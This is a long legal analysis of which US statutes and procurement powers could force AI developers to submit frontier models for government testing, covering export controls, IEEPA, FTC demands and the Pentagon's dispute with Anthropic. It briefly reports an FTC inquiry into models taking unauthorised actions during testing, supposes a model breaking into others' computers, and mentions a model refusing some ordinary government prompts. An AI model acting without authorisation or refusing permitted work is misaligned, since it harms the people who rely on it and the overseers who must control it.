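ECRA does not mention safety tests, but its licensing powers are broad enough to include them. Commerce may attach "conditions or restrictions" to a licence, carry out inspections before granting one, and demand whatever information it needs to administer the statute. Officials deciding whether a model would help a foreign military have reason to want it tested first. Commerce could therefore make a licence conditional on CAISI examining the model.

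The condition has force only if the developer needs the licence. A licence requirement for model weights would give it that force, because a frontier developer cannot easily avoid exporting them. Suppose BIS told a company that it needed a licence before any foreign employee could work with the weights of its next model, and offered the licence in return for 30 days of testing. The company could lawfully refuse and finish the model with only American citizens and permanent residents. But if a third of its researchers were foreign, it would probably agree to the test. BIS would then have achieved something very close to compelled submission without having to show that a domestic user's prompt is an export.

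Such a scheme would be limited to ECRA's purposes, so Commerce could test whether a model would help a foreign military or an attack on infrastructure, but could hardly test whether it gives bad medical advice. A licence requirement also could not stop the developer from releasing the model to Americans. That made no practical difference in June, because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, but it might next time. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect information on citizenship and nationality. A developer with that information could release a model to Americans while it argued with BIS about access for everyone else.

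BIS would have even more bargaining power if it relied on § 744.22 again. It reviews licence applications under that rule with a presumption of denial, so a company that rejected the test could expect to be denied a licence.

Commerce came fairly close to this arrangement in June without using a formal licence. In its 26 June letter restoring approved organisations' access to Mythos 5, the department said that it had evaluated the models' "diversion risks" and that Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place, Axios reported. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the path in the president's June order, according to S&P Global. He is probably right about model weights,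 but to restrict customers who only send prompts, he would be relying on a meaning of "export" that BIS has never had to defend in court.

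## Do emergency, communications or consumer-protection laws authorise review before release?

Export controls don't stop a developer from releasing its model to Americans. To get around this, government lawyers would probably turn to the president's emergency powers and consumer-protection law. None of these laws gives the government a general power to approve models before release. The emergency statutes mostly cover dealings with foreigners. The FTC, however, can compel a developer to produce documents and testimony that CAISI can only request, and it began doing so in October 2026.

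### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the main sanctions statute. Before using it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He may then investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit many kinds of dealings, but only those involving property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

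The foreign threat would be fairly easy to establish. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, and in 2023 President Biden relied on that emergency for a planned rule on cloud computing. A president who feared that foreign hackers would use a new American model could rely on the 2015 emergency too, or declare a new one.

The requirement of a foreign interest is a bigger obstacle. A developer that sells access to a bank in London is dealing with a foreign company, but a sale to a school district in Ohio involves nobody foreign. The government might point to the developer's foreign shareholders, and it would have some support, because courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an American charity's assets on the ground that its beneficiaries were foreign. But if a few foreign shareholders were enough,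 IEEPA would reach almost every large company in the country, and a court would probably hesitate to go that far.

The Act lets the president require records and reports about the transactions it covers. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, he could also use it to make American developers undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, or to make foreign developers meet security standards before selling theirs in the United States.

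IEEPA also has an exemption that is hard to apply to AI. The president may not use the Act to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" such as publications, films and news feeds, unless the government already controls their export on certain security grounds. Congress wanted to protect books and newspapers from sanctions. In 2020 TikTok invoked the exemption against the first Trump administration, which had tried to ban the video app under IEEPA. A federal judge in Washington blocked the ban on downloads, finding that it was probably an indirect restriction on the videos TikTok's users exchanged.

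An AI developer could make the same argument about a chatbot, since people use it to obtain text. But TikTok's users had already made their videos, while a model generates its answer after the customer asks. The Treasury's sanctions rules have long limited the exemption to material that already exists when the parties make their deal. On that reading, the exemption would not cover the answers but might cover the finished weights, even though weights are much less like a newspaper than the answers are. After *Loper Bright*, a court need not accept the Treasury's reading. The *Existing Authorities* memorandum treats the status of weights as unsettled.

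### What the tariff ruling implies for new uses of the Act

In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", 16 words apart in the statute. Six justices agreed that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. None of the Act's nine verbs refers to raising revenue, and no earlier president had used it for tariffs in half a century.

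This reasoning does little to weaken the legal basis for an ordinary ban. "Prohibit" is one of the nine verbs, and the majority gave blocked imports and prohibited transactions as examples of what the Act allows. Leaving aside the exemption for informational materials, an order that stopped a developer from serving customers in a hostile country would have fairly strong legal support.

An order to submit a model for testing would be harder to defend. The government could argue that IEEPA lets the president "compel" a "use" of property in which a foreigner has an interest, and that a test is a use. But this reading joins two words that are nine words apart in the Act, and the government could probably cite no past example of a president using the Act to examine an American product before its sale. On the other hand, only Congress can impose a tax, and a test is not a tax. The words "investigate"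 and "compel" also come much closer to describing a test than "regulate" does to describing a tariff. IEEPA also lets the president act through licences, so the government would do better to make testing a condition of a licence for foreign sales, as Commerce could under ECRA.

The outcome might also depend on the major questions doctrine, which only Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices relied on. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary reading of the text was enough. The law firm Venable (2026) points out that the Court has not settled what counts as "vast economic and political significance". It has also not settled whether the doctrine requires a clear statement from Congress or is only one aid to reading a statute. Roberts tied his rejection of a foreign-affairs exception to the doctrine closely to tariffs, and left open what might apply to "other powers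 that implicate foreign affairs". If the three dissenters accepted a new use of the Act, the government would need only two more votes. It might find them for a limit on foreign access to a dangerous model, but a licensing scheme for domestic releases would involve no foreign property to which the Act could apply.

A developer might also have to obey an unlawful order for a long time. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but they paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided the case, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Importers can claim refunds of tariffs, but a developer that kept a model off foreign markets for most of a year might find that its competitors had overtaken it.

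### Foreign suppliers and cloud customers

Two sets of rules use IEEPA for narrower purposes. One comes from Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019 and which covers technology that enters American networks from abroad. The Commerce Department can prohibit a transaction or attach conditions to it if the technology comes from a company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct, and if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China, Russia and Iran. In 2024 the department used these rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

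Commerce's 2021 rules under the order listed AI among the technologies they covered, so the department could probably treat a Chinese model as it treated Kaspersky's software. It could demand information, require changes or force the model off the American market. The rules would also cover an American developer if its product contained an adversary's technology, for example if the product was built on open weights from a Chinese laboratory. They would not normally cover a model that OpenAI or Anthropic had trained from scratch.

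The second set of rules concerns companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any deal with those customers that could result in the training of a powerful model suited to "malicious cyber-enabled activity". These reports could have warned the government about a model before it existed. But the proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would not have required a report on an American company's own model or a test of it.

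The Biden administration had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. The identity checks also rest on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so that part would be easier to revive. According to *Existing Authorities*, the cloud proposal caused much less controversy than Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. That is probably because the proposal's link to a foreign threat was obvious.

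### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) dates from 1934 and is essentially a wartime power. Once the president proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, he may close or take over radio stations. He may do the same with any device that emits radio-frequency radiation and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress extended the power to these devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy bombers could find American cities by following radio signals.

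The *Existing Authorities* memorandum suggests that the definition could "arguably" cover most of the computers and data centres that run AI, because nearly all electronic equipment emits some radiation. This reading is a stretch, since these computers are not navigation aids. The memorandum considers such a use unlikely and "completely unprecedented".

Even if a court accepted that reading, the section would be poorly suited to reviewing models. It gives the president power over equipment and does not require anyone to write a report or hand over test results. Closing a data centre would cut off every business that used it, while the developer could run the same model elsewhere. If the president seized machines holding an unreleased model, the government would have the weights, but it would owe the owner compensation and might still need the company's engineers to run the model properly.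 A review programme also has to work every time a developer finishes a model, whether or not there is an emergency.

The neighbouring section 606(d), which covers wire communications, would let the president cut a data centre's connections, but only during a state or threat of war. That makes it even less useful for routine review.

### What the FTC can make a developer disclose

The FTC needs neither an emergency nor a foreign connection. It has two main ways to compel information.

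Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order a company to file special reports or answer written questions about its conduct and practices. The FTC uses the section for studies, so it does not have to suspect the company of breaking the law. A company may petition to limit or quash the order. If it refuses to comply, the FTC can sue and seek penalties, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders for an Up-Close and Personal* (2026). The article covers orders on personalised pricing that the FTC issued to nine large companies in October 2026.

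The FTC has used section 6(b) on the AI industry before. In January 2024 it asked about Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. In 2025 it sent orders on chatbots to companies including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, asking among other things how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment".

A question about testing before deployment is very close to what a reporting rule for frontier models would cover. Section 6(b) has one advantage over the Defense Production Act here, because the FTC would not have to connect its questions to national defence. It could ask every leading developer how it tests models that are still in training and what the latest tests found. It could not use the section to send in staff to run the models, because the section requires only reports or written answers.

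When the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The demand can call for documents, written answers, testimony and physical objects, but the agency has to ask a court to enforce it. In June the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that if a company ignored a demand, he would sue over the underlying violation when he already had enough evidence, and would otherwise enforce the demand (Vasant, 2026, *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*).

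A demand of this kind can certainly cover the records of past safety tests, but it is much less clear that it can cover the model itself. The FTC could argue that weights are electronic files and therefore documents. The developer would reply that the agency could learn what it needed from test records, without copying the company's most valuable secret. A judge might well agree, at least until the FTC showed that the records were inadequate. Even a right to copy the weights would not allow the FTC to make the company run the model for the agency's testers.

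### What the FTC can do about a dangerous model

Under the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts found its new model safe, when they had warned that it would help people break into bank accounts. The FTC could obtain the experts' report, sue for deception and seek an order against the company. If the developer had made no claim about safety, the FTC would have to prove unfairness by showing that the release was likely to injure consumers and that the injury outweighed the model's benefits. That would be hard to prove for a general-purpose product.

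The FTC can also turn some voluntary promises into enforceable ones. If a company tells its customers that it submits every major model for independent testing and then skips a test, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, as it has long treated broken privacy promises. But a company can avoid this risk by promising less.

The unfairness test covers practices "likely" to cause injury, so the FTC does not have to wait for an injury to occur. The FTC Act also allows the agency to seek an injunction against a company that is "about to violate" the law. This is the closest the FTC can come to delaying a release. Unlike under preclearance, the developer could go ahead unless the agency learned of the launch in time and persuaded a judge that this particular model was probably unlawful.

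The remedies after a violation can be severe. *Existing Authorities* notes that the FTC has usually settled its data-security cases by requiring better safeguards and outside audits. In several cases it has also made companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data. A settlement with a frontier developer could require testing before each new release. The memorandum suggests that the FTC could build "something resembling a licensing regime" in this way, one company at a time. But in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order telling the medical laboratory LabMD to make its data security reasonable, because the order was too vague to enforce. An instruction to "test models adequately" could fail for the same reason.

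The FTC could also try to issue a general rule declaring it unfair to release an untested frontier model. It would have to show that the practice was prevalent and go through a slow procedure with public hearings, and the rule would probably face a major questions challenge. The FTC's authority is particularly poorly suited to the risks that most concern the national-security agencies. Help with designing a biological weapon is some way from the consumer injuries the FTC normally deals with, such as stolen passwords.

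### The 2026 inquiry into AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The investigation had been under way for months, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). A senior official told Reuters that it covered the whole industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that had examined safety incidents for both companies.

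The inquiry became compulsory on 14 October, when the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a civil investigative demand. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but the agency did not describe their contents. Axios reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that the demand sought material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*.

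On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson confirmed this to Axios and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The FTC did not name the executives or confirm whether any of the others worked for OpenAI. By early November it had announced no enforcement action against either company.

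From these accounts, the FTC appears to be asking for records and testimony. No account mentions a demand for access to a model, a copy of its weights or a new test. The demands are not public, so their 50 pages could include such a request, but Anthropic would have had good reason to warn investors about it.

Even so, the inquiry reaches further into the period before release than the FTC's usual work. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that it examines what models did during testing, including unauthorised actions. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model is exempt from FTC investigation just because no customer has used it yet. If an unreleased model breaks into somebody else's computers, the FTC can ask what happened and what the company knew. Unless it used section 6(b), it would have much more trouble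 justifying the same questions about a model that had stayed inside its test environment.

The FTC's powers may also matter to a newer White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Ferguson is one of its leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The group has since told AI companies that reporting and fixing security incidents is a national-security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, notes that nobody has specified how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that failed to report. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump's announcement did not say what authority the group would have. The FTC could compel much of the same information, but it would have to use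 its own procedures and connect its demand to its own statute.

For an American developer with a model it trained itself, the powers compare as follows:

| Authority | Report facts | Hand over test results | Give access for testing | Delay a release | Withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Yes, about dealings with foreigners | Probably, if relevant to those dealings | Possibly, as a condition of foreign sales | Foreign sales only | Foreign customers only |
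| Executive Order 13873 rules | Only if the product contains a foreign adversary's technology | Same limit | Possibly, as a condition of sale, with the same limit | Same limit | Same limit |
| Proposed cloud-customer rule | No; cloud providers would report on foreign customers | No | No | No | No |
| Section 606(c) | No | No | Only by seizing equipment, on a doubtful reading | Only by closing or seizing equipment, on a doubtful reading | Same as for delay |
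| FTC section 6(b) orders | Yes | Yes, for existing results | No | No | No |
| FTC civil investigative demands | Yes, in an investigation | Yes, for existing results | Doubtful | No | No |
| FTC action against unfair or deceptive practices | Through a court order or settlement | Through a court order or settlement | Through a settlement, for one company | Only if a court orders it | Through a court order or settlement |

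## Can the government make review a condition of buying AI?

The government can refuse to buy a model until the developer supplies documents or lets officials test it. It doesn't need regulatory power to do this, because the developer can decline the sale. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court compared the government to a private business that may choose its suppliers and set its own terms. Current purchasing rules require testing before the government uses a model, but not before its public release.

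### What agencies ask for

In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The term mainly covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. An agency that cannot see inside a model may test it by sending it questions and studying the answers, so remote access can be enough. In a companion memorandum on purchasing, the office told agencies to write contracts that let them keep checking a product after they buy it.

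The budget office added rules for language models in December 2025. Vendors must supply documents, such as the model's acceptable-use policy and a summary of how it works, to show that the model meets the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The executive order behind these rules directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

The military goes further with its own systems. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. A contract therefore gives the Pentagon access to the model,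 independent testing and the power to refuse to use it, but not the power to block its public release.

### The limits on a buyer's terms

Federal procurement law allows an agency to impose restrictive conditions only to the extent that it needs them for the purchase or another law authorises them. An agency that wants to put a model on its own network can easily justify testing that model first. It would find it much harder to justify requiring every AI vendor to submit all its models to CAISI 30 days before public release, including models the agency will never buy. The Pentagon, for example, has used a version of Claude built for national-security customers, and it would learn only a limited amount about that version from a test of the public one.

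A president could try to make voluntary review a condition of federal business under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets him set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. President Carter used the Act to deny large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines, which were voluntary for everyone else. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the policy because Carter could plausibly link it to cheaper purchasing. This is the most helpful precedent for a review condition. But when President Biden used the Act in 2021 to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, several appeals courts blocked him, largely because they thought he was making health policy rather than buying goods efficiently. A rule about models the government does not buy would look more like Biden's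 policy than Carter's.

The government could avoid much of this difficulty by buying early access for testing as a separate service, although a developer could still refuse to sell it.

The First Amendment also limits the government as a buyer. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who had criticised the county commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, but that courts must weigh this protection against the government's interests as a buyer. An agency may therefore turn down a developer for refusing a test, but it generally may not do so because the developer's chief executive criticised the president.

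A purchasing condition does not bind a developer that sells nothing to the government. Developers that do sell to it may earn only modest revenue from those sales. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement, for example, was worth up to $200 million over two years. The government puts much more pressure on a developer if it also stops its contractors from using the developer's model. Anthropic told the court in California that the Pentagon's measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

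Grants can carry similar conditions. An agency that pays a university to build a model can require the university to test it, if the law behind the grant allows this. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the government could not use the grant to control what they said outside the programme. Grant conditions would in any case give the government little influence over companies that get their money from customers and private investors.

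### How the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began

The military had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", and on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

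In his ultimatum to Anthropic on 24 February, Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act or to label the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

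Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes that let the government exclude a supplier from certain purchases. Anthropic challenged his use of each statute in a different court, because Congress sends disputes under one of them directly to the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
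| What the government must fear | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
| What it protects | National-security systems | Certain information-technology products |
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
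| Position in late November 2026 | The government may not enforce it | In force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

### The government's case

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that reserved a say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that nobody can fully see how an AI model works and that a hostile company could hide changes in a new version. He also objected to Anthropic's suggestion that the military could call the company and ask for an exception to its limits. Even if Anthropic never refused, a commander might reasonably not want to make that call during a battle.

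Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the litigation, defended this position after the California ruling. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he agreed that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he thought the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when such an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

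The Pentagon also had a practical reason to want more than the right to stop buying from Anthropic. Other contractors build Claude into their products, so the Pentagon could cancel its own agreement and still receive the model through them. Rita Lin, the judge in California, pointed out that Michael's memorandum did not include this reason for the designation, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

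### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier. She ruled against the government because it had also issued an order covering agencies with no military role and banned private business with Anthropic. In her view, these actions together used the government's power over the public rather than its power as a customer. The Pentagon conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

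She found that the government had acted largely in retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's conduct also did not fit its stated fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The following month the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

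The technical case had weakened too. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot reach or alter a model once the military has installed it, the government stopped pressing the point and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tests each version before use and decides when to install it, and it offered no evidence that these tests would miss such a change.

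Lin therefore held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert attacks rather than open disagreement about a contract. She also found that Hegseth had not properly considered less drastic measures and that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond first.

One part of Lin's ruling helps the government. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown that he had clearly exceeded his authority. She left open whether a president without a retaliatory motive could tell agencies to buy only from developers that accept voluntary review.

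### Why it lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

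Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority in September. The case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713. Anthropic argued that the phrase covers only malicious acts because it follows sabotage and malicious tampering in the statute. Katsas held that it covers any supplier who shapes what a product can do, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that he distinguished the California case because section 3252 is narrower.

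The two courts also emphasised different facts. Lin described the disputed limits on military use as purely contractual because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit relied on the model's training and the possibility of updates. It also cited earlier refusals by Claude, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Lin discussed one incident in which the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

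Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading seems better, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority's reading implies that all of them manipulate their products. The statute requires further findings, including that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but those findings offer little protection if judges accept them with so little scrutiny.

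The majority also rejected the claims of retaliation and denial of due process. It treated the lack of advance process as harmless because a response from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This argument is uncomfortable because any official who has already made up his mind could use it to excuse not hearing from the company first.

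Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, warning that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The government's position is hard to reconcile with a ruling that could reach most of the industry. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018, but three cases are limited evidence for a prediction.

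For now the section 4713 order stands, so contractors must keep Claude out of the Pentagon work it covers. The California ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban on commercial dealings and from most of the agency cut-offs that followed Trump's direction.

### What this means for a developer that refuses voluntary review

Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI throughout the dispute, so neither court had to decide what the government may do to a developer that refuses review. Both rulings are still useful for answering that question.

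The government may decline to buy an untested model, so a developer that wants the sale will probably have to allow a test. A developer could reasonably turn down CAISI's pre-release review and still let the Pentagon examine the version it is buying. If the Pentagon then refused to deal with the developer, the developer would have little ground to object unless the Pentagon had refused because of the developer's speech or had broken procurement rules.

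A supply-chain designation would be harder to justify on the refusal alone. Declining a test does not manipulate a product, even in the D.C. Circuit's broad sense of the word. The government would have to say that the untested model might contain something harmful, and the developer could answer that testing it before use was an obvious, less intrusive measure. But the government might not need to mention the refusal if it argued, as it did with Claude, that the safeguards in the developer's model might block a lawful military task. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the ruling may extend the statute to domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

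A developer that refuses quietly would also have a weaker retaliation claim than Anthropic's. Lin's First Amendment ruling rested on Anthropic's public criticism and on officials' angry references to it. A developer that explained its refusal publicly would have better evidence of protected speech, but the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's claim despite such evidence, and a company cannot bring a section 4713 challenge in a more favorable court.

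A designated developer could still release its next model to the public whenever it chose, because section 4713 controls what the government and its contractors buy. The Pentagon would also lose its contractual right to test that model, so it could know less about the model than if it had remained a customer.

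## What would the Constitution allow if a statute authorised compelled submission?

If Congress clearly authorised an agency to compel review of frontier models, the objections from *Youngstown* and the major questions doctrine would mostly no longer apply, because both concern a lack of authority from Congress. The Bill of Rights would still limit what the agency could do. A duty to report test results would probably survive a challenge, as would a duty to give the government access for testing, if the statute included a few protections. The constitutionality of a ban on releasing a model without approval would be in real doubt, especially for a developer that wanted to publish the model's weights.

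No court appears to have ruled on a law compelling developers to submit frontier models. Most of the decided cases below concern subjects such as films, hotels, pesticides and encryption software, and only two concern AI products. Applying any of them to compelled review requires inference.

### Are weights or outputs speech?

A developer that relies on the First Amendment must first show that the rule burdens speech. Courts have been most willing to treat software as speech when it is source code. In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him in 1999 because cryptographers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before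 a new ruling, so the opinion in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but added that courts must consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

Mark and Scher think a model's training code probably qualifies for protection, since engineers read it, discuss it and teach it. They think the weights do not qualify, because people don't discuss a trillion parameters one at a time and the weights instruct a machine rather than a person. They compare weights to object code, which they read *Bernstein* as leaving unprotected, but the panel expressly left that question open. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck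 down limits on the sale and use of prescription data and described creating and sharing information as speech.

Outputs have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them as the speech of the person using the model. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, goes further, arguing that the First Amendment protects outputs whether or not a human chose the words. He bases one argument on the reader's right to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. He bases another on the developer's choices in selecting training data and setting guardrails, which he compares to the editing that the Court treated as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and arrange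 posts.

In an early ruling in 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a chatbot company over a teenager's suicide, because the company had not persuaded her that its chatbot's words were speech. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point.

Barthold's argument about readers seems right for a chatbot that answers questions. It is much weaker for a model that sends commands to a power company's server, because nobody there reads them for information. Mark and Scher make a similar distinction between speech and conduct, but admit that it is hard to apply when nearly everything a model does begins as text. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Mark and Scher advise policymakers to plan for a high level of protection, and Barthold mostly attacks rules about chatbots for children and professional advice. His argument would matter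 for a ban on release, but a confidential test does not change what anybody can read.

### Reporting test results

A duty to report is compelled speech, so a developer's best objection would come from the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards a court might apply.

| Standard | Where courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
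|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of noncommercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual disclosures by businesses | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

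Disclosure laws usually survive review under *Zauderer*, while laws subject to strict scrutiny rarely survive. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost to disclose that they might still owe court costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply the same lenient standard to a California law that made pregnancy centres tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion, because the notice was not about the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial subject.

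A developer would argue that the dangers of AI are controversial too. Similar arguments have worked in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024 the court blocked two California laws, one requiring social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, and the other requiring online services to report the risks their products posed to children. In both cases the court thought the state was making companies take positions on contested questions rather than report facts.

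A test result is closer to what the Ninth Circuit has let states demand. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an Oregon requirement that drug makers report pricing information to a state agency. On 9 November 2026, it ruled on two California climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), it let the state require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it found that the state probably could not make them report their suppliers' emissions or publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change. Those assessments required predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

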